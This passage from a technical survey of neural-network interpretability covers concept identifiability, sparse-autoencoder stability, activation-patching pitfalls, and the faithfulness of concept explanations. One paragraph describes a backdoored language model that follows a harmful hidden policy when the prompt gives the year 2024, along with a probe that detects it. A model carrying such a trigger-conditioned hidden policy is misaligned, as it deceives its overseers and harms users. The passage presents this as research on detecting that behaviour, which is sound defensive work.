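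The comparison may still leave "predator" and "sleek body" mixed, because sharks are the only class with either one. A class with only one of them, such as crocodiles, could help separate them. With enough such classes, all the concepts that differ between classes can be identified, except for their order and a possibly uneven rescaling of each one. If only some concepts have enough contrasts, the guarantee still covers those, which is more realistic than a theorem that fails altogether when one concept doesn't meet its assumptions.

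Zheng and colleagues exclude linear Gaussian models, so their result does not apply to the rotation example. It also concerns the concepts that generate the pictures, and a network may have discarded or combined some of these. To learn what the network represents, an analyst would have to apply the theorem to the network's activations and justify its assumptions there too.

### Searching a network that is already trained

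Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, studied this harder case, in which the network already exists and the analyst has no labels. They assume that its activations are a linear mixture of the true concepts and that it ignores everything else in the picture. They then compared four ways of recovering the concepts:

| Method | Assumption about the concepts | Further assumption |
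|---|---|---|
| PCA | uncorrelated, with unequal variances | their directions are at right angles |
| ICA | independent, at most one Gaussian | the mixing loses no information |
| Disjoint mechanisms | none about their distribution | each concept affects its own pixels |
| Independent mechanisms | none about their distribution | their effects on the pixels are at right angles, and the relative strengths change between pictures |

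The last two methods are new. One looks for directions in activation space whose gradient maps cover separate regions, and the other looks for directions whose gradient maps are at right angles to each other. The first could separate a bird's head, wings and legs, because they occupy different pixels, even if large wings usually came with long legs.

In the experiments, how well a method recovered the concepts depended heavily on choosing the right assumption. Leemann and colleagues trained a small classifier on pictures of geometric bodies and scored each method's recovery of the true concepts from 0 to 1. When the concepts were independent, ICA scored 0.65 and disjoint mechanisms 0.37. When floor and background colour were correlated, ICA fell to 0.31 in one condition, while disjoint mechanisms scored 0.39. In networks that generate pictures, the new methods improved on the network's own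 axes by up to 29 percent.

In a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of birds, the disjoint mechanisms method first found a direction that ran from black birds to white ones. No one knows the true list of concepts for those photographs, so this is only an encouraging example. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most real pictures don't strictly meet their conditions. Colour and shape, for instance, affect the same pixels. Their theorems also require as many dimensions as concepts, so they don't apply to a network with superposition.

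### Different seeds, different latents

Researchers can test how reproducible a dictionary is by retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using the same activations in the same order. They paired the latents of two SAEs so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

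SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their latents, while SAEs with about 33,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42 percent. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, and on average about 35 percent of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these latents had convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its partner in another SAE was just 0.10. A single training run can therefore miss concepts that people would find meaningful.

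Paulo and Belrose attribute these differences to training, which can stop at many different dictionaries that no small change would improve. In principle, one of those dictionaries could still be the unique best answer, so the results don't prove that the concepts are strictly unidentifiable. An analyst with a single SAE faces much the same practical problem either way, but a better training method could fix only the disagreement that comes from training, not disagreement that comes from unidentifiable concepts.

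In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. About 52 percent of the latents recurred in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while about 10 percent were unstable, recurring in no more than 5 percent of them. With ten times as much training data, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent.

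Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing some stable latents made the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions much worse, while removing four times as many unstable latents did little damage. They removed more unstable latents to make the comparison fair, because those were active less often. Thirty-nine percent of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned word fragments, compared with 11 percent for stable latents.

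The unstable latents also occupied much the same part of activation space in every run. One would expect this if each SAE had chosen different axes within a shared region, as in the rotation example. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial concepts in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the concepts' directions in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the shared region took up roughly 60 percent of the available dimensions, compared with 2 out of 32 in the artificial experiment, so the evidence for this explanation is much weaker there.

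They also trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, and nearly all the stability disappeared. Automatic descriptions still scored well on that network, as Heap and colleagues had found for other networks with random weights. Repeating the SAE training can therefore reveal a problem that description scores don't detect.

A stable dictionary may still be wrong. For example, PCA would find the same "stripes plus grass" direction in the three photo fragments every time. In GPT-2, SAEs with the ordinary penalty on active latents had almost no unstable latents, but they rebuilt the activations less accurately than Top-K SAEs.

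### One dictionary, two descriptions

Even a perfectly reproducible dictionary may allow several descriptions of the same activation. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and two latents may be active at once. The activation (4, 4) equals 4 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but it also equals 1 times the first plus 5 times the third. Both descriptions are exact, and each uses two latents. If the second direction represented "grass" and the third "straw", two SAEs with this dictionary could encode the same photograph differently, one using the grass latent and the other the straw latent.

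*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that such dictionaries exist in general, so comparing directions alone cannot establish that two SAEs agree. It also proves that the descriptions are nearly unique if latents that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions. An analyst can measure how distinct these directions are on real activations without checking every possible combination. The paper's modified SAEs were more stable than standard Top-K ones and reconstructed activations more accurately.

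### Larger dictionaries are not just finer

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that larger dictionaries do more than divide concepts more finely. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

Some latents from the larger SAE duplicated what the smaller one already had, so adding them made the reconstructed activations less accurate. Others improved the reconstruction, which means they carried information the smaller SAE had missed. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smaller one.

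Larger SAEs also combined concepts. For example, a small SAE can represent pictures of three shapes in three colours with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, so that only the "blue square" latent is active. As with "stone" and the letter "s", the penalty on active latents favours the larger SAE's solution, although it adds no information and obscures what a blue square and a blue circle have in common.

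To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a further SAE on the directions of a large SAE's latents. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein down into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time. The parts explained 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the sum of the parts leaves out a good deal of a latent such as "Einstein". The results also don't show that the parts are more basic for GPT-2, since a model that often has to complete sentences about Einstein may well use "Einstein" as a single concept.

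In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion. They assume that a fixed set of sparse concepts underlies the activations and that these concepts occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary of the same size can describe the activations exactly with as few active concepts per input, and that any smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many for some input. A dictionary that is too small should recover the most common concepts, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones.

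Their informal example is a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every morning. A single word for "pavement-and-tree" would be efficient until the person had to describe a tree on its own, which would take that word plus another for "without the pavement". Separate words for "pavement" and "tree" are then just as concise and more flexible.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that turn each text into one list of numbers. About 70 percent of the latents in SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their latents, compared with at most 15 percent for PCA. Broad concepts, such as regions or groups of species, sometimes disappeared in larger SAEs but came back in even larger ones.

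This is good evidence that SAEs don't divide activation space arbitrarily. It is compatible with the finding that some latents are combinations, because 30 percent of the small SAEs' latents did not persist, and the two groups studied different kinds of models. Persistence is also limited evidence, since all the SAEs are trained to find sparse descriptions and could repeat the same mistake. For practitioners, Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, whereas the theory of Peng and colleagues supports using the largest SAE that available compute allows, with the right number of active latents.

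### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) proposes that researchers report explanations of neural networks with their uncertainty, as other sciences usually do with measurements. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues similarly analysed a language model with random weights and found apparent signs that it represented the sentiment of film reviews.

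They treat an explanation as a simpler model that should answer questions about the network. The researcher states which questions matter, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure errors. The quality of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average error of e's answers over all the questions

For an SAE, each question might be "What is the activation for this text?", and the admissible explanations would be all dictionaries of a given size and sparsity. The task is identifiable if only one explanation, apart from harmless changes, has the lowest value of L. If several do, the researcher should report all of them, or at least their range, instead of only the one the program returned. In the rotation example, the researcher should report the plane that contains both concepts, without any axes.

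Méloux and colleagues also ask researchers to test each explanation against rival hypotheses. The simplest rival is that the same analysis would find an equally good explanation in a network with random weights. Others involve shuffled labels or randomly rotated activations. If the real network does better than all of twenty random versions, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05, so twenty are enough for a basic test.

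Some of this is already practical for SAEs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely measure how consistent SAEs are across runs. With suitable design choices, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents from different runs of Top-K SAEs. A researcher could report the share of runs in which each latent recurs, alongside the typical share for a network with random weights.

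But a measure of uncertainty can't correct a bad assumption. A hundred SAEs that all learn "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square" would agree closely, and the small spread would make the result look more certain than it is. Asking fewer questions doesn't help either, because it can only leave more explanations possible. In the rotation example, also asking what happens when only the stripes change would narrow the answer down. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory research, which aims to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

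### When several answers will do

Whether a decomposition must be unique depends on its purpose. Some researchers doubt that uniqueness is necessary. Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE's latents as a useful way of dividing up activation space, not as a list of what the model "truly" uses. But Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for high-stakes uses such as steering and oversight.

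Prediction does not require a unique set of concepts. The pairs (s, g) and (p, q) contain the same information and gave the same zebra score. Someone who wants to detect harmful text can choose whichever latents work best on new, labelled examples. Searching for hypotheses does not require a unique set either, provided that somebody checks each hypothesis independently. Training SAEs with different seeds may even help, because each SAE can lead to hypotheses that the others did not.

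Removing a group of related concepts can also work with any axes that span the same subspace. Deleting both p and q from an activation has the same effect as deleting both s and g. Steering with a single latent is riskier, since a step of length 1 along p adds 0.71 of stripes and 0.71 of grass. An engineer can still use that step if tests show that it works as intended and the extra grass does no harm, but it would be inaccurate to describe it as a change to one concept.

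Showing that a concept is absent takes much more evidence than showing that it is present. An auditor who finds no latent for deception in one SAE might find one in an SAE trained with a different seed. The same problem affects counting a model's concepts, and comparing the model before and after further training using a separate SAE for each. Two SAEs for the same version of Pythia shared only 42 percent of their latents, so a latent that appears only after further training may not be a result of that training.

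The right axes are most clearly needed to find out which of several related properties caused an error. Leemann and colleagues give the example of a ResNet-50 that labelled a traffic light at night "jack-o'-lantern", apparently because most training pictures of jack-o'-lanterns had dark backgrounds. An engineer who knew that darkness was responsible could add pictures of jack-o'-lanterns in daylight. A direction that mixed darkness with glowing lights might predict the error just as well, but the engineer could not tell from it which of the two to vary in the new pictures.

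## From a located concept to an explanation of a decision

Suppose the engineer has found a direction that stands for darkness and nothing else. It remains to show that darkness made the network call a traffic light a jack-o'-lantern. Such an explanation combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- **The concept is readable.** A probe can predict it from the activations.
- **The network uses it.** Changing the concept inside the network changes the output, at least for some inputs.
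- **It accounts for this decision.** Without the concept, the network would have decided differently.

Suppose an activation records stripes (s), grass (g) and the time of day. The zebra score is 3s + g, and the horse score is always 2. A probe could read the time of day perfectly, but neither score depends on it. The network does use grass, but in a photograph with s = 1 and g = 0.2, "zebra" wins with the grass (3.2 to 2) or without it (3 to 2). Without the stripes, the zebra score would be 0.2 and the label would be "horse", so the stripes account for this decision. The explanation is less clear when s = 1 and g = 3. Removing either concept alone leaves a zebra score of 3, so neither is necessary for the label, but removing both changes it to "horse".

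Some uses of a concept only require that it can be read from the network's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and followed a harmful hidden policy when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) computed a direction from a few pairs of prompts in which the model answered yes or no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. This direction detected when the model was following the harmful policy with an AUROC above 0.99, although none of those prompts contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour. That is enough for an alarm, but explaining a decision also requires showing that the network uses the concept.

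### Removing, adding and swapping

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether a network uses a concept by removing it. The researcher trains a linear probe with weights w and subtracts the part of the activation h that lies along w:

h̃ = h − (h · w / |w|²) w

For h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), the dot product is 4 and |w|² is 2, so the result is (3, 1) − (4/2) × (1, 1) = (1, −1). The probe's output is now 0. A new probe may still detect the concept in the remaining dimensions, so the researcher trains one, removes its direction too, and repeats until new probes fail to detect it. The rest of the network then runs on the altered activations.

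If removing information about a concept lowers the network's performance on a task, that information probably contributed to the performance. If performance stays the same, the network may still use the concept, because it may have a second copy elsewhere. Barez and colleagues also warn that removal can leave part of the concept behind or damage other concepts.

Such damage can mislead an analyst in the earlier example of a misdirected probe. The activation was (c + n, n) for stripes c and grass n, and the best detector of stripes was (1, −1). For a striped animal with a little grass, the activation is (2, 1), and removing the detector's direction changes it to (1.5, 1.5). A class score that depends only on the second number, the grass, rises from 1 to 1.5, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the class depends on stripes.

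Steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, tests whether the direction can influence the output. Barez and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism, because the addition may affect several concepts at once or work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. A direction that works for one task or kind of text may also fail for another.

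A swap, which researchers call activation patching, replaces the concept's value for one input with its value for another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the basic version with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and stores one component's activation, then runs the model on the second prompt and replaces that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

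To test a single direction v of length 1, the researcher swaps only the part of the activation that lies along it:

patched activation = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Here h_A comes from the Eiffel Tower prompt and h_B from the Colosseum prompt. Removing the information along v tests whether it is necessary for the answer, while swapping it tests whether it is enough to change the answer.

### A swap through an unused pathway

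A swap can change the answer even when the network doesn't use the direction. Suppose the model answers "Paris" when a score is positive and "Rome" when it is negative, and the score has two parts:

score = r + y

The number r bypasses the layer under study and reaches the output through the running total. It is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum. The layer's activation is (x, y), where x is 2 for the Eiffel Tower and −2 for the Colosseum, but no later calculation uses x. The number y could affect the output, but it is 0 for both landmarks, so the layer ordinarily contributes nothing to the answer.

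| Swap in the Colosseum run | Layer's activation | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, 0) | −1 | Rome |
| First number only | (2, 0) | −1 | Rome |
| Second number only | (−2, 0) | −1 | Rome |
| Whole activation | (2, 0) | −1 | Rome |
| Along the direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 2) | 1 | Paris |

The landmarks differ along the diagonal direction because they differ in x, while changes along it affect the output because they change y. The Eiffel Tower's activation has a component of 1.41 along this direction and the Colosseum's has −1.41, so the swap adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) = (2, 2). This gives y a value it doesn't have for either landmark. The analyst sees the answer change to "Paris" and wrongly concludes that the direction stores the landmark's location, when the swap itself created the pathway that changed the answer.

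Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common inside feed-forward blocks. If a block's internal list has 16,384 numbers and the running total has 4,096, the block's output weights cancel at least 12,288 dimensions of the internal list. The values along those dimensions can still differ between inputs, as x does. The danger is greatest when a program searches for the direction whose swap best changes the output, because the search selects for that effect, whatever pathway produces it.

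They found a real case with sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They searched one feed-forward layer and found a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although an earlier study had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction for the same information elsewhere in the model, and this one passed further tests of its role. They consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to the problem.

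Makelov and colleagues' argument may also explain why Hase and colleagues could replace a fact by slightly changing one layer's weights, even when the model didn't seem to store the fact in that layer. They show that such an edit is approximately equivalent to a swap along one direction, so it too could work through a normally inactive pathway.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute the word "illusion". They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition of an illusion, so a test based on it could reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues consider sound. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions, but credit them with advancing the field.

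The disagreement is partly about how to describe such a layer. Makelov and colleagues point out that one could also say it contains two directions, the two diagonals in the example, that both carry the information and normally cancel out. They find this implausible as a general account, because nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would then contain such a pair. Either way, the comparison in the table can serve as a quick check. If swapping the activation along one direction changes the answer but swapping the layer's whole activation doesn't, the analyst needs more evidence before saying that the network uses that direction.

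### Importance scores for concepts

Swaps and removals show whether a concept matters, but an explanation usually also ranks concepts by how much they matter. In their comparison of K-means, PCA and NMF, Fel and colleagues show that the usual ranking methods are attribution methods applied to concepts instead of pixels. If u is an activation's list of coefficients in the dictionary V, and g is the rest of the network, the output is approximately

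y = g(uVᵀ)

The coefficients are now the inputs of a function, so any attribution method can score them:

- The gradient of y with respect to u_i is the directional derivative that TCAV uses.
- Integrated Gradients accumulates this gradient on the way from a baseline, such as all coefficients at 0, to u.
- Occlusion sets one coefficient to 0 and records the change in y.
- CRAFT multiplies the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the variation in y depends on each one, alone or in combination with others.

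The scores are needed because a dictionary is chosen to rebuild activations, not to explain decisions. Fel and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a St Bernard, where the concept "grass" may be essential for rebuilding the activation but irrelevant to the label.

Concept scores therefore have the same weaknesses as pixel scores, including their dependence on the choice of baseline. Take the zebra score 3s + g and a photograph with s = 1 and g = 1. Compared with a baseline of no stripes and no grass, stripes contribute 3 and grass contributes 1. But if the baseline is a typical animal photograph with s = 0.2 and g = 1, stripes contribute 2.4 and grass contributes nothing. Both calculations are correct, even though only the first assigns any of the score to grass. A coefficient of 0 may be just as unusual for the network as a black picture, although it seems a more natural baseline.

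Another weakness is that a concept's score may not show how the output would change if the concept changed. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to functions whatever their inputs represent, so it also covers concept coefficients when the rest of the network is flexible enough. Concepts add a further problem, because setting the stripe coefficient to 0 leaves all the other coefficients unchanged, but a photograph of the same animal without stripes would probably also have different coefficients for contrast, coat colour and "horse". The score therefore describes an edited activation, which may not match any possible photograph.

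### When the scores are exact

The difficulty largely disappears in the last layer before the output, where many classifiers compute each class score as a weighted sum of the activation. If w is the list of weights for a class and b a constant, then

score = b + Σ u_i (v_i · w)

where v_i is the direction of concept i. Each concept's contribution is u_i (v_i · w), and setting its coefficient to 0 lowers the score by exactly that amount.

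Fel and colleagues prove that four methods rank concepts in the best possible order here: Integrated Gradients, Occlusion, the gradient multiplied by the coefficient, and a random-masking method called RISE. The best order makes the score fall as fast as possible when one sets the coefficients to 0 in order of importance, and it also does best on two related tests. The plain gradient isn't one of the four methods. If v_i · w is 2 for stripes and 5 for a mane, and a photograph has coefficients of 3 and 0.1, the contributions are 6 and 0.5. The gradient would rank the mane first, although the photograph hardly contains one.

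These contributions are exact only for the rebuilt activation, so whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild remains unexplained. Each contribution also applies to only one class score. If stripes add 6 to both the zebra score and the tiger score, they don't explain why the network chose "zebra" over "tiger". The calculation covers only the network's last step, so it doesn't explain how the earlier layers arrived at "stripes".

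Scores for individual pictures can still explain errors that a ranking for the whole class would hide. For the class "lemon", Fel and colleagues found that peel texture was the most important concept in 90 percent of the pictures. The network classified an orange as a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof because of its wedge shape. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40 percent of the time.

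A linear last layer also allows a different kind of explanation, which identifies a set of units whose values guarantee the decision. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) assumes that every unit's value lies between 0 and 1. It looks for a set of units that, if kept at their present values, ensure that the predicted class wins whatever values the other units take. Removing any unit from the set must break this guarantee.

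Suppose "cat" beats "dog" by 3a + b − c, and a picture has a = 0.9, b = 0.8 and c = 0.1. Fixing a alone is enough to guarantee "cat", because even in the worst case, with b = 0 and c = 1, it wins by 2.7 − 1 = 1.7. Fixing b and c together is also enough, because the margin is still 0.7 when a = 0, but fixing only one of them is not. The picture therefore has two minimal explanations that share no units, and the order in which the program tries to drop units determines which one it returns.

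The guarantee is stronger than anything an importance score offers, but it requires units limited to a fixed range. Most current networks don't have this limit, and Hoarau and colleagues say that enforcing it may be impractical. Their "concepts" are also single neurons, which may not mean anything to a person. To make the result readable, they turn it into a heatmap with Integrated Gradients or a similar method, but the guarantee for the units doesn't extend to the highlighted pixels.

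### Measures that flatter concept explanations

A set of concepts with importance scores is faithful if someone can use it to work out the network's output. Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that the usual tests make concept explanations look more faithful than they are.

Many tests delete concepts in order of importance and give an explanation a better score if the class score falls quickly. But nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Setting a coefficient to 0 or painting over part of a picture may leave some of the concept in place, affect other concepts, or produce an activation so unusual that the network's response means little.

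Other tests feed the concepts into a further calculation and check whether it reproduces the output. One of them trains an extra network with about a million weights to rebuild the original activation, then runs the rest of the original network on the result. A good result may be due to the extra network, which readers of the explanation never see. These tests also ignore the importance scores and check only one class.

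Kumar and Ahuja's alternative uses only what the reader has, which is each concept's strength and importance. It multiplies the two, adds up the products for each class, and compares the totals with the network's real outputs. One of their measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch.

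They checked the measures on explanations whose relative quality they knew. For the perfect explanation, they took a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of objects and used its own last-layer weights as concepts and importances. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and then the concepts as well. The first three columns of numbers show how often each test's calculation and the network agreed on the top class.

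| Explanation | Test with an extra network | Test that rebuilds the activation | Kumar and Ahuja's sum | Error of the sum in class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random importances and concepts | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

The test with an extra network scored pure noise far above the perfect explanation. Making the importances random didn't change the result of the test that rebuilds the activation. It also hardly lowered agreement on the top class, even with Kumar and Ahuja's own sum, so that agreement is a poor measure.

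They then tested seven methods for finding concepts, with five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder did best, with a probability error of 0.195, so on average about a fifth of the probability was on the wrong classes. CRAFT had an error of 0.878, although it agreed with the network on the top class for 90.6 percent of the pictures. In a network that estimates people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's explanation was off by an average of 3.67 years, and another method's by 32.6 years.

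This is convincing evidence against the older tests. It is less conclusive about CRAFT, whose concepts come from one class at a time. Kumar and Ahuja also apply them to pictures of other classes, and name this as one cause of the large errors. CRAFT's importance scores also measure shares of variation and weren't designed as multipliers in a sum. An explanation could therefore fail this test and still correctly identify what mattered for its own class. The test covers only the last layer, and it doesn't measure whether people understand the concepts, since the explanation that did perfectly was a list of raw weights.

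### Predicting a classifier from its concepts

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps a reader predict the model's outputs, as in the studies of huskies and foxes. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human readers with language models, which made it possible to compare explanations in more than 20,000 settings. The classifiers being explained sorted short biographies by occupation, film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion.

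The reader, usually GPT-4o-mini, first received a description of the task and, in most conditions, the important concepts for each class. Concepts were mainly described by listing the five words that activated them most strongly. In some conditions the reader also received 20 texts with the classifier's decisions. It then predicted the classifier's decisions on 20 new texts, which came without explanations. The classifier had misclassified half of the texts, so the reader could not predict all its decisions just by classifying the texts correctly.

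| Source of the concepts | Change in the reader's accuracy compared with no explanation |
|---|---|
| NMF | +7.6 points |
| Sparse autoencoder | +3.9 points |
| ICA | +3.5 points |
| Single neurons | +2.1 points |
| PCA | −1.8 points |
| Singular value decomposition (close to PCA) | −2.8 points |

PCA rebuilds activations with the smallest possible error, yet readers did worse with its concepts than with no explanation. NMF's lead is smaller than it looks because NMF works only on classifiers without negative activations. When Poché and colleagues compared NMF with single neurons on the same classifiers, NMF led by only 1 point. Single neurons ranked first on one of the two classifiers they had adapted for NMF.

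Explanations made no significant difference when classes had their real names. They helped only when Poché and colleagues replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0". The three best methods then produced gains of about 15 points without example decisions and 4 to 6 points with them. Much of the larger gain probably arose because concepts such as "surgery" and "scalpel" let readers guess that Class_0 meant surgeons, which they otherwise had no way of knowing. The smaller gain is better evidence that concepts reveal something about the classifier.

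Poché and colleagues acknowledge that human readers might rank the methods differently. Their study didn't compare concepts with highlighted words, so it can't show whether concepts help more than attributions do.

### A network whose concepts add up

These methods are approximate because they are applied to networks that weren't designed to be explained. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes an image classifier whose outputs are exact sums of concept contributions. The classifier has a sparse autoencoder between two layers and passes on only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation, so nothing can bypass the concepts.

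The other layers are of a special type called B-cos. A unit with weights w of length 1 computes

output = (w · x) × |cosine of the angle between w and x|^(B − 1)

With B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. This equals a weighted sum of the inputs with weights (0.6, 0), which depend on x. For any given picture, a chain of such layers reduces to a single weighted sum. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues can therefore divide a class score exactly among the concepts, and each concept's activation exactly among the pixels. For one picture of a school bus, the colour yellow accounted for 4.3 percent of the score.

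Contributions that add up exactly to the output still don't measure how the output would change if an input changed. In the example, the first input contributes 1.8 and the second contributes 0. But if the second input drops from 4 to 0, the cosine rises to 1 and the output rises from 1.8 to 3. The second input affects the output despite its contribution of 0 because it helps determine the weights.

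Adding the concept layer lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by less than 3 percent. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of contribution, the class score fell faster than when they ordered them by gradients or by CRAFT's measure of importance. Kumar and Ahuja distrust this kind of deletion test, but the exact sums don't depend on it.

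They also asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable the concepts were on a five-point scale. The concepts scored much higher than single channels (the network's own units). For early-layer concepts that people found hard to interpret from example pictures alone, adding a pixel map raised the rating by about half a point on average, and by 2.5 points for the concept of an upward-facing curve. These ratings measure how meaningful the concepts seemed to people, and Baer and colleagues' experiment showed that people judge their own understanding poorly.

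Pixel and concept explanations can be compared directly on one error, in which the network labelled a picture of basketball "volleyball". The pixel maps for the two class scores didn't make clear why. The concept contributions showed that a ball, jerseys, a person in a shirt and bare limbs all counted towards both classes, while one other concept supported only "volleyball" and another only "basketball". This is more informative than the maps, although Parchami-Araghi and colleagues chose the example themselves. The concept names also need careful interpretation, because the researchers called one of the shared concepts "person with shirt", while an automatic labelling program called it "rugby".

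### Concepts on a saliency map

*ConEx* combines the two kinds of explanation for networks that already exist. A language model proposes visible attributes for each class, such as a yellow beak for the hornbill, and a segmentation program looks for them in the pictures. The method computes a difference-of-means direction for each attribute that occurs often enough. For a new picture, it makes one map of where the concept is present and multiplies it by an ordinary attribution map, so that only regions bright on both stay bright. It then adds up the concepts' maps, each with the weight

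(class probability − class probability with the concept's region blanked out) / class probability

Because the attribution method is interchangeable, the paper can compare the same method with and without concepts. A high insertion score means that revealing the brightest pixels first quickly raises the class probability, and a low deletion score means that removing them first quickly lowers it. The results are for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

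| Attribution method | Insertion, alone | Insertion, with concepts | Deletion, alone | Deletion, with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 47.5 | 57.0 | 15.5 | 9.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.9 | 58.7 | 12.7 | 8.9 |
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 58.4 | 59.0 | 9.5 | 8.7 |

Concepts improved all three methods, but the gain was large only for the weaker two. Part of the gain may come from the shape of the regions. SHAP's scores are scattered, and restricting them to coherent parts of an object would probably help even if the parts had no names. Running the method with meaningless regions of similar size would separate the effect of shape from the effect of meaning. The deletion test also favours the method somewhat, because the method's weights already measure what happens when a region is removed.

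In the paper's study, 58 participants saw a highlighted concept in a picture and chose the matching explanation from five. They were right 72 percent of the time with *ConEx*, 58 percent with ACE and 34 percent with a third concept method. The study didn't include plain attribution maps.

FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images, provides a cleaner test than blanking out pixels. Researchers can remove a beak or a wing and still have a normal-looking picture, so they know how much each part matters to the network. *ConEx* scored slightly higher than the best attribution method at covering all the important parts (0.78 against 0.76), covering only important parts (0.64 against 0.61), and distinguishing between classes (0.92 against 0.88). However, *ConEx* had received the test's own list of bird parts as its concepts.
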